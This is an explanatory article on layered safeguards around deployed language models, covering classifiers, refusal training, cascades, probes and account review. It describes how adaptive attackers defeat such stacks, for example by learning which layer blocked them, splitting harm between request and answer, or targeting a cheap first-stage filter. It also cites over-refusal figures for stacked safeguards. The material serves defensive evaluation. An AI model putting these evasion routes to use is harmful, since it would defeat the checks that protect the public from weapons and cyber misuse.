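# Layered safeguards and monitored zones against adaptive misuse of AI systems

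## What are layered safeguards, and what is a monitored zone between them?

Layered safeguards are several protections around one deployed AI model, arranged so that a harmful request must get past all of them. The model is usually a large language model that people use through a chat window or through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. Nearly all users want something harmless, but a few want help with a weapon or with breaking into someone else's network, and the same abilities that help a vaccine researcher can help them too. Developers therefore train the model to decline harmful requests, use other models to check its inputs and outputs, and later review accounts that raised concerns. This arrangement, often called the stack, deals with people who misuse a model, which is a separate problem from a model that acts against its own developer.

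Developers use several layers of protection because each one sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request so that a model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks work on one question but not the next. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field, so it worries developers more. The person who finds one is likely to be an adaptive attacker, someone who knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to fit it.

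To learn how often attacks succeed, developers pay for red-teaming, authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard so as to measure and improve it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test questions for which an attack obtains a useful answer. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 (a safety report published with the model) instead gives a rate per attempt. Red-teamers on the platform Gray Swan produced 277 successful reports in 28,367 attempts, an attack success rate of 0.98%. A determined person makes many attempts, so their chance of succeeding at least once is higher than this rate.

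### One request on its way through the stack

Suppose someone with little scientific training asks a public chatbot for practical help producing a dangerous pathogen. The request first goes through a classifier, a model that scores a request, an answer or a whole exchange for harm. The developer picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it.

Every threshold trades one error for another. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Imagine a million exchanges, of which 100 are truly harmful:

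| Threshold | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (detection rate 70%, false positive rate 0.05%) | 70 | about 500 | about 12% |
| Low (detection rate 95%, false positive rate 5.5%) | 95 | about 55,000 | about 0.2% |

If a flag means refusal, the low threshold is unworkable, because the developer turns away about 54,500 more innocent users to stop 25 more harmful exchanges. If a flag only triggers a closer check, the low threshold may be the better choice. The detection rates and the 100 harmful exchanges are invented, but the false positive rates are modelled on a system that Anthropic ran on live traffic in December 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic on for closer examination and that the system as a whole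 flagged 0.05% for refusal.

GPT-5's request check also works in two steps. A fast classifier checks only whether the content concerns biology. The pathogen request plainly does, so it goes on to a monitor. This slower model reasons about the case and decides which category of biological risk the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI reports a detection rate, also called recall, of 0.960 for the topic classifier and 0.838 for the monitor on deliberately difficult examples. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 0.737 for the classifier and 0.647 for the monitor. OpenAI chose to favour recall and concedes that the checks will sometimes block safe uses. These figures are a poor guide to precision in live traffic, where harmful cases are rare, because precision depends on how common such cases are in the sample.

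If the request is worded oddly enough to score low, it reaches the model itself, whose refusal training is the next layer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all help with weaponization and to withhold detailed, usable assistance on dual-use topics, meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. Instead of refusing outright, the model can give an answer too general to act on. When red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote prompts to break this training, the reasoning version of GPT-5 avoided an unsafe answer in 92.1% of cases, compared with 82.9% for the earlier model o3. That leaves about one prompt in thirteen for the other layers to catch. A year later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ too much for the two results to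 show a trend.

If the model begins to answer, another classifier reads the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier reads only requests and another reads only answers, as the model writes them. The second classifier can miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

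Finally, if the answer gets through, the developer can still review the user's account. Account-level monitoring means judging a user's requests together over time, which can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. At OpenAI, automated systems and human experts on biological threats check GPT-5 conversations for people trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI bans those it finds, tries to recognise them if they return under another account, and in extreme cases may notify the police. When someone uses GPT-5 through another company's product, OpenAI may see only a label that the company attaches to each of its customers. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's page for developers, OpenAI blocks that label from all future GPT-5 requests if it establishes a violation with high confidence, and the company can lose its own access after repeated violations.

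Sources differ on which safeguards belong in the stack. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) names three typical components: the input filter, the trained model and the output filter. OpenAI lists model refusals, classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which begins after the model's answer has been sent. The broader definition is more useful here because defenders learn much of what they can about an attacker after that point.

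### Where the idea comes from

In military strategy, defence in depth means deliberately giving ground to gain time to respond. A commander who expects a strong attack keeps some of his forces in prepared positions well behind the frontier. He lets the attack lose momentum as it pushes from one position to the next, then strikes back once it has slowed. At Kursk in 1943, the Red Army drew the German offensive into several prepared lines and then counter-attacked.

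Computer security adopted the phrase and most of the layering, but less of the timing. Official definitions collected in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* show the shift. In Oman's definition, several layers guard against the failure of a single component. In the definition from NIST, the American standards institute, people, technology and operations together "establish variable barriers across multiple layers and missions". Both definitions are mainly about redundancy, so that if one barrier fails, another still stands.

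The most common image for layered safeguards comes from the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason wanted hospitals to ask why their defences had failed instead of who had blundered. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, except that the holes "are continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm comes when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes are slips by people on the spot. Others are what Reason calls latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers or managers built in and that may lie dormant for years. In an AI stack, a dangerous subject missing from a classifier's training data would be a latent condition.

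McKenzie and colleagues apply the Swiss cheese model, which was about hospitals and power stations, to AI. They trace defence in depth to cybersecurity, although the strategy is older than computers. The change of setting matters because an attacker looks for the holes, whereas the model, as Perneger (2005) observes in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action".

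The third source is the perimeter network, which engineers usually call a DMZ after the demilitarized zone between two hostile states. A company that runs a public website must let strangers reach the web server, but it wants to keep them away from its internal files. So it puts the server on a small, separate network between two firewalls, devices that let some connections through and block others. The outer firewall lets traffic from the internet reach only this middle network, and the inner one lets very little of it continue into the company. Administrators can monitor the middle network, and an intruder who takes over the web server must still get past the inner firewall to reach the internal files.

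A developer would like a similar zone around a model, where doubtful traffic can enter without being trusted yet. The analogy holds only until an answer is delivered. In a network, the valuable things lie behind the inner firewall, so an administrator who notices an intruder in the middle zone can cut the connection before he reaches them. With a model, the answer itself is the valuable thing, and the developer can't recall it after delivery, when the user has read it and may have saved it. Anything the developer notices after that can only protect later answers or help to stop the user before he uses the one he has.

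Another, smaller difference is how traffic is selected. A DMZ receives traffic because of its destination, whether or not anyone suspects it. A developer has to identify suspicious traffic first, so the monitored zone can work no better than the check used to identify that traffic.

### The monitored zone

A monitored zone is a stage between two layers where the defender watches suspicious traffic without clearing or refusing it, and can still act. A log that nobody reads is not a monitored zone, because it gives the defender no chance to act. Neither is a filter that refuses all suspicious traffic, since that leaves nothing to watch.

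"Monitored zone" is a description, not an established term, and a search of the AI literature for it will find little. Researchers instead write about escalation, which means sending a suspicious case on for closer examination instead of refusing it, and cascades, in which a check that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate check that takes more. They call checks that run after the fact offline monitoring and account review. These checks aren't limited to customers. Anthropic, for example, uses "offline monitoring" in a risk report to describe checks on internal use of its programming tool Claude Code. All these methods leave a gap between suspicion and decision, which can occur in four places in a deployed stack.

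One monitored zone lies between a classifier that uses little compute and one that uses more. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) instead of its text. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines the two classifiers' scores. Because the probe escalates exchanges instead of refusing them, its designers could accept frequent errors. The full system flagged for refusal about one of every 110 exchanges the probe escalated. GPT-5's topic classifier is also a first check, but its task is easier because it detects a subject, while the Anthropic probe detects harm. A biology student's homework therefore routinely enters OpenAI's monitored zone, so entering it is almost no evidence against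 a user.

The second place is inside the answer, while the model is still writing it. Language models produce text piece by piece, so a classifier can score the unfinished answer and stop it partway. The developer has to decide what the user sees in the meantime. Showing the text at once keeps the product quick, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that part of a harmful answer may then reach the user before the output filter reacts. Holding the text back avoids this but delays the answer. OpenAI uses both methods in its API. It may show flagged users nothing until the monitor has confirmed that the output is safe, so that only they face the delay. In other cases, it may run the monitor during generation and interrupt the answer. This zone can overlap with the one between classifiers. Anthropic's probe, for example, runs throughout generation, so its escalations happen in the middle of an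 answer.

The third gap is between the delivery of an answer and the later review of the account. The DMZ comparison fails here because the user already has the text, and the provider can only try to respond before it is used to cause harm. OpenAI claims that if harmful help slips past its checks on GPT-5, it can detect this and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm. The claim is plausible for biology, where someone with instructions still needs materials and a good deal of laboratory work. It would be much weaker for attack software, which someone can run within minutes of receiving it. Later review also requires a record of what happened. OpenAI has agreed to keep no generated text for certain business customers, so for them it relies on screening the text for biological and chemical danger without retaining it.

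In this gap, the defender can limit what an account can do and monitor it more closely, rather than ban it or leave it alone. With Astra, OpenAI refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and its monitoring uses more context for high-risk users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that this caution is trained into the model, so its refusal boundary can move for a flagged user.

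The last place is between public and vetted access. Vetted access means giving identified and approved users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the two as one set of model weights in two configurations. The public gets Fable 5, which has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. At release, Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 unless its classifiers trigger, in which case it scores about as well as another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who triggers the public safeguards therefore loses some capability, but not necessarily all help.

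This zone holds users rather than individual messages. Judged by a single request, a virologist whose legitimate question the public model declines looks much like the novice with the pathogen. But she can say who she is and where she works, which the novice would be reluctant to do. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it was building a special access programme for the life sciences, and it said it would weigh each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. Approved customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but weaponization would stay blocked for them too.

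## When do several layers protect better than one?

The usual argument for layers is a multiplication. Suppose a classifier on requests misses 10% of harmful attempts, the model's refusal training gives way to 10%, and a classifier on answers misses 10%. Suppose also that they fail independently, so that a failure in one layer makes failure in the others neither more nor less likely. One attempt in ten then gets past the first layer, one in a hundred gets past two, and one in a thousand gets past all three:

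0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If layers fail independently, three mediocre ones would protect as well as one excellent one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the example to ten techniques. If each fails one time in ten, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times, while a single technique that fails a tenth as often as any of them would still fail once in a hundred.

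The 0.1% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and an attacker can try again. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 10% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 3,000. The attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average, because the expected number of tries is 1 divided by the chance of success on each try.

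Treating each attempt as fresh, or independent of the last, is a strong assumption. Suppose the stack fails 1% of the time on one harmful question in ten and never fails on the other nine. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but an attacker who tries one randomly chosen question 1,000 times now has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation can also underestimate the attacker's chances, since an attacker who learns from refusals makes better attempts over time. It also assumes that nobody closes the attacker's account, although several hundred failed attempts give the developer several hundred chances to notice the attacker.

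Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks, because the attacker knows only part of the system and its owner doesn't know what the attacker will try or when. Some security specialists disagree, on the grounds that an attacker's actions are intentional rather than random. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the numbers are hard to estimate, and nearly impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. But a comparison between two designs can hold over a wide range of numbers, and the invented 10% here is meant only for such a comparison.

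### Weaknesses that every layer shares

The multiplication depends on independence, and independence is rare. Suppose 2% of attempts defeat every layer at once, perhaps because the developer trained all of them on examples that omit the same subject. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 8.2% of the remaining attempts. If the layers fail independently on those, the share that gets past n layers is:

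0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082ⁿ

| Number of layers | Share let through if independent | Average attempts needed | Share let through with a 2% shared weakness | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 100 | about 2.7% | about 38 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 2.1% | about 49 |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 10 billion | about 2.0% | about 50 |

With the shared weakness, the second layer provides most of the added protection, the third helps a little, and the next seven add almost nothing. More layers of the same kind cannot bring the share of attempts that get through below 2%, because that requires a layer that catches some of the attempts the others all miss.

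Real layers rarely divide so neatly into attempts that beat all of them and attempts that beat them independently. A more general rule, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to two safeguards that see the same input, uses the correlation ρ between their failures:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1% plus 9% times the correlation ρ. A correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%, and at a correlation of 1 the second layer adds nothing. The benefit of a second layer therefore depends heavily on the correlation, which designers often have to guess. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, puts the combined attack success rate at 0.8% for an assumed correlation of 0.3 and at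 about 8% for an assumed correlation of 0.7.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. They hired separate teams to write programs for the same task, hoping that two programs that each failed once in a thousand demands would fail together only once in a million. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments showed that failures were quite strongly correlated, although the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single programs. Using separate teams can't remove one source of correlation, because the programs receive the same inputs and some inputs are hard for everyone.

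*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes redundancy from independence. A system is redundant if more than one element can do the job. Its elements are independent only if the failure of one doesn't substantially raise the chance that another fails. Besides keeping the layers separate, Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each one especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. If designers manage that, the layers could in theory do better than multiplying their individual failure rates predicts, because the threats that beat one layer would be those another handles best.

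Dung and Mai ask how far techniques for aligning AI systems share weaknesses. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, by argument rather than experiment. The three that fit most easily into current training, including the standard method of rewarding answers that human raters prefer, share almost all their failure modes. Dung and Mai say this is because all three depend on the same training process. These techniques are meant to give a model the right aims, so the results don't carry over directly to misuse filters. Still, a developer who builds several classifiers from one base model and one set of examples should expect similar overlap in their failures.

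### Attackers who learn which layer stopped them

So far the attacker has started from nothing each time. Suppose instead that he can tell which layer stopped him, and that whatever got him past one layer keeps working while he changes the rest. He needs about ten attempts to pass the first layer, ten more to pass the second and ten more to pass the third:

10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts, instead of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

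(Strictly, the average is 28, because the attempt that first passes one layer is also the first try at the next.) With a fourth layer, this attacker would need about ten more attempts, while someone without feedback would need 9,000 more.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart and he starts again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then joins them, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit in his hands. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Simon wanted to explain how complex organisms could evolve in the time available, but the same arithmetic applies to an attacker who can keep finished pieces of an attack.

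The figure of 30 attempts depends on two conditions, and a developer can work against both. First, the attacker must be able to see which layer stopped him. If a request stopped by the first layer gets the same response as one stopped by the third, he can't tell which part to keep. Second, he must be able to solve the layers separately. A change that gets a request past one check may make it fail another, and then he loses his progress. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues probably helps here, because it leaves him no separate answer check to solve. When the conditions hold only partly, the number of attempts falls between 30 and 1,000. The conditions do sometimes hold, as when McKenzie and colleagues defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

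### Do real safeguards fail on the same inputs?

Few researchers have checked whether several layers protect better than one. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak refusal training: a guard model (a separate language model that classifies requests and answers), two probes, two filters on the wording of the request, and two measures that change how the model generates its answer. They used an automated attack that took the defence into account to try to obtain answers to 100 harmful questions. The attack succeeded on 74% of them when the model had no safeguards.

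With the guard model removed, the strongest of the remaining six safeguards let through 65% of the questions on its own. On 47% of the questions, the attacker had beaten all six safeguards when each was tested separately, so a developer could estimate from those tests that the full stack would let through 47%. It let through 57%. Stacking the six safeguards helped, but less than half as much as estimated. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. When the six-layer test was repeated on Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, the estimate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%, slightly worse than the best single safeguard.

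The safeguards' failures overlapped heavily. Leaving out the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlation between two safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the questions. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62, so the overlap alone is not good evidence that the safeguards share blind spots. Most of it seems to come from the questions, because the model gives some harmful answers far more easily than others. By one of the paper's estimates, this difference in difficulty accounts for 71% of the association on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. These are small, old models facing single-message attacks, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current commercial stack. The gap between layers tested singly and layers tested together is more likely to carry over, because it arises when one layer changes the input to the next.

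Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers fail together when there is no attacker. The layers in this study are related to misuse filters, but they check the actions of AI agents, which are models that can run commands themselves. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. A list of 174 fixed text patterns alone missed more, 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the list and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

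A different kind of check therefore added more than another judge. Using a second judge from another company made little difference, which fits the finding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models are both wrong, they often agree. More accurate models agreed more, so two classifiers may become more alike as their developers improve them.

Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. When Yang added patterns to the list, the list's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the stack let through exactly the same cases as before because the other layers already caught everything the new patterns did. The list also missed 53% of actions from a field its designers hadn't covered, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write actions that avoid them.

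### What layers cost harmless users

An attacker has to get past every layer, but so does everyone else. If each of three layers wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests, independently, the share they refuse together is:

1 − 0.995³ = about 1.5%

If three layers each wrongly refuse 0.5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes fall mostly on different requests, together they refuse about 15,000 in a million, compared with 5,000 for a single layer. If all three made their mistakes on the same requests, the total would stay at 5,000. A layer that differs from the others therefore tends to catch more attackers but also to turn away more innocent people.

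A stack of safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless prompts that it would answer with any one of those safeguards alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, the model refused 60 of the prompts at least once. With all seven in place, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused under any single safeguard.

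Escalating flagged requests to a closer check reduces the number of harmless requests refused. Suppose the check wrongly confirms one in twenty of the harmless requests it receives. The three layers still flag 15,000 harmless requests in a million, but the developer refuses only about 750. To keep refusals that low without the check, each layer could wrongly flag no more than about 250 requests, instead of 5,000, and would have to miss more attacks.

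Escalation depends on the closer check, which sometimes clears harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. If it clears 5% of the harmful requests it sees, the whole system can't catch more than 95%, however good the earlier layers are. Three layers that refused requests without escalating them would have caught 99.9% in the independent case, but with those 15,000 refusals. The closer check therefore deserves much of the effort.

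A layer also has to lead to a decision, because escalating an action to a human has the same effect as allowing it if nobody is there to review it. In Yang's test, one judge asked for human review instead of blocking on 47 of the 560 bad actions. Counting those as caught made it look like the most accurate judge, with a miss rate of 1.4%, but counting them as missed raised the rate to 9.8%. Across the study, the choice of how to count escalations reversed five conclusions.

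Escalation also helps against an attacker who learns from refusals. When a request is refused, he learns that his last change failed. If an escalated request looks to him like any other, he doesn't learn which layer flagged it, and the 30-attempt route becomes harder to follow.

### The case for one strong layer

Budgets are limited, so each new layer takes money and attention from the others. Imagine a developer who can afford either three layers that each miss 10% or one that misses 0.5%. The better purchase depends on the attacker:

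| Situation | Average attempts against three layers | Average attempts against one strong layer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no feedback | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2% of attempts beat all three layers, no feedback | about 49 | 200 |
| Independent failures, attacker sees and keeps what works | about 30 | 200 |

Three layers protect better only in the first row, and a capable attacker will try to avoid those conditions. He can look for a weakness that the layers share or attack each layer at its weakest point. If he is skilled enough to beat every layer of a given quality, adding more of them may hardly slow him down. For example, a company can install any number of consumer firewalls and virus scanners and still not stop a state agency that knows of an unpublished flaw in the underlying software.

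Complexity is another disadvantage of layering. With more parts, the whole defence is harder to understand, and it is easier to make a mistake in the argument that it is safe. The parts also interact, sometimes in ways that an attacker can use. The 23 extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test resulted from such interaction, but they did not harm security.

A safety engineer might reject the choice between one good barrier and several poor ones, and argue that developers should build the best barrier they can and then add another, because the point of the Swiss cheese model is that no barrier works every time, including the one its builders trust most. This advice is sound when a developer can afford the second barrier, but it doesn't help a developer with a fixed budget decide how to divide it.

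A better reason to divide it is that nobody really knows whether the strong layer's miss rate is 0.5%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has found a universal jailbreak that beats this layer every time. Its expected miss rate is then about 5.5%, eleven times higher. Adding a layer of a different kind that misses 10%, and that the jailbreak doesn't affect, brings this down to about 0.55%. The worry is realistic. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test let through 3% of attacks by the first automated attacker and 19% by a second, which used a different method and about a thirtieth as many tries. A developer who had tested only against the first would have trusted the guard far too much. Adding the other six layers of the stack gave no measurable improvement over the guard alone.

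Improving a single layer also brings diminishing returns. Once a classifier catches nearly everything its developers can think of, halving its remaining misses may take more effort than adding a simple check of another kind. Some threats need their own layer, since a classifier trained on biology does little to catch attack software.

A weak layer can still be useful against an attacker who will eventually beat it. If he can work on each layer separately, he needs only about ten more attempts to beat the 10% layer, on top of 200 for the strong one, so the weak layer barely slows him down. But most of those attempts end in a flag, and the developer can use the flags to find him before he succeeds.

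## How do the classifiers around a deployed model work?

Most of those flags come from classifiers. To train one, a developer needs a definition of harm and many examples, and both are hard to get for weapons. A loose definition such as "dangerous chemistry" would flag a parent's question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, and genuine requests for help with a chemical weapon are too rare in ordinary traffic to learn from. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote the rules first and then had language models write the examples.

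### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic calls the written rules a constitution. The rules list, in ordinary English, the kinds of content the classifier should block and the kinds it should let through. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing the most tightly restricted chemicals, and with evading the controls on buying them.

The permitted side is longer and covers about forty chemistry subjects, from fireworks to food preservation, and even very basic information about chemical weapons. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money and writing ransomware. Anthropic presumably leaves these to the model's refusal training and other safeguards so that this classifier can specialise. According to Sharma and colleagues, specifying the permitted content is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

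The training examples come from a helpful-only model, which Anthropic trained to help but not to refuse. It writes requests in every category on the list, both permitted and prohibited, and then answers each one. A second model removes any refusals. Software then produces more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier trains on the same content in many forms. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, Anthropic adds harmless material, which it collected from contractors rather than from its users.

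When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without collecting data by hand. Larger classifiers and more training data both raised the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, but Sharma and colleagues warn that weak attack examples can make the classifier worse. Any gap in the list also carries over to every classifier that learns from it, which is one way layers can come to share a weakness.

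### One classifier for requests, another for answers

The first system had two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Both were language models that Anthropic fine-tuned (trained further) for this task. The request classifier receives the whole input inside a template that describes the task, and the next word it predicts serves as the verdict. Because the answer classifier reads only answers, Anthropic also trained the request classifier to block requests that try to set up a code with the model or ask for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the request.

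The answer classifier works while the model is writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. To learn this, the classifier practises on answers whose final label Anthropic already knows, and training reduces the following loss, or total penalty:

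loss = λ × L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty for giving a low probability to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when the classifier gives that label a 90% probability and about 2.3 when it gives 10%. The sum runs over every token, so recognising a harmful answer early lowers the total penalty. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It stabilises training, and λ sets its weight.

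There are two natural ways to calculate pₜ. One uses the score at the current token. The other uses the highest score so far, which fits the real situation better, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer and later low scores can't bring it back. But with the highest score, each training example corrects the classifier at only one token, and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the current score sₜ and move gradually to the highest one:

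pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Stopping an answer partway is useful only if the harmful part hasn't already appeared. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took each answer that the answer classifier had blocked, cut it off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge the text up to that point. That text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. The surrounding software also has to stop the answer when the classifier flags it. During public testing of an earlier prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

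### What the first version cost

That prototype, which Anthropic built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. That refusal rate was acceptable in a robustness test but not in a product. For the next version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

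With these thresholds, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the figure is fairly uncertain. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, as one would expect from a classifier for chemical weapons.

The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's prices per token and 1,000 exchanges from live traffic. Inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, because inputs can include a long conversation or an attached document. About 97% of the text the classifiers processed was input, and the guarded model processed all of that input too. A cheaper system would have to avoid processing most of this input twice.

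### Reading the request and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues kept the constitution and the synthetic examples but changed most of the rest. Their first reason was that attackers, in further tests, had found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless to a classifier that read one without the other. These attacks often made the model's answers less accurate, but the loss varied widely, so a better attack might reduce accuracy only a little.

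A single exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time together with the request. This catches answers that look innocent alone and makes some disguised requests easier to recognise once the model has begun to answer them. The change needed no new kind of training, because the existing request classifier worked well when given whole exchanges.

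Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single stronger one, the exchange classifier. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt as in the older design. Cunningham and colleagues could have kept a separate answer classifier as well, but they chose the simpler system. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, mainly because it used a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku to check answers, while the older design used a smaller one.

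### Escalating instead of refusing

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small language model reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which they trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share f of traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is:

c₁ + f × c₂

For the same traffic, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Counting the second stage as 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage classifier alone used three times less, so the cascade itself only about halved the compute. It couldn't save much more because the first stage still had to read everything, which took 77% of the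 total. Even if nothing had reached the second stage, the average would have been 0.33.

A flag from the first stage leads only to another check, whereas a flag in the 2025 system ended the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the great majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. The system refused about 360 exchanges in every million, but it would have refused about 100,000 if they had used the same threshold for refusals.

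This is the shortest-lived of the monitored zones. A chemistry student can enter and leave it in the middle of an answer without noticing, since her answer doesn't change if the second stage clears it. The zone lets the developer judge the 10% of exchanges that most need it more carefully, using a check that would be too expensive to run on all of them.

However, the zone protects only against what enters it. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 95% of those. The cascade then catches 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93%, a little less than the second stage would be expected to catch if it read everything. If the first stage flagged only 70%, the cascade could catch no more than 70%, however good the second stage was. This is why the first stage's low threshold matters so much, and why an attacker might do best to concentrate on that stage, which takes the least compute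 to run.

### Probes

The next saving came from work that the guarded model does anyway. As it processes each token, it computes activations at every one of its layers, which the system normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, W for the learned weights and b for a constant. The total inside the brackets is the score, or logit, zₜ. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50%, 4 becomes about 98% and −4 becomes about 2%.

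A probe adds almost no computation to a model that is already running. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier built from the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The comparison excludes the computation for running the larger model itself, which is fair only because that model has to run anyway.

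A simple probe makes two kinds of mistake in a live conversation, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to deal with both. The first is the stray spike, when one odd token gets a high score in an otherwise harmless text. To smooth these out, they average the scores over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

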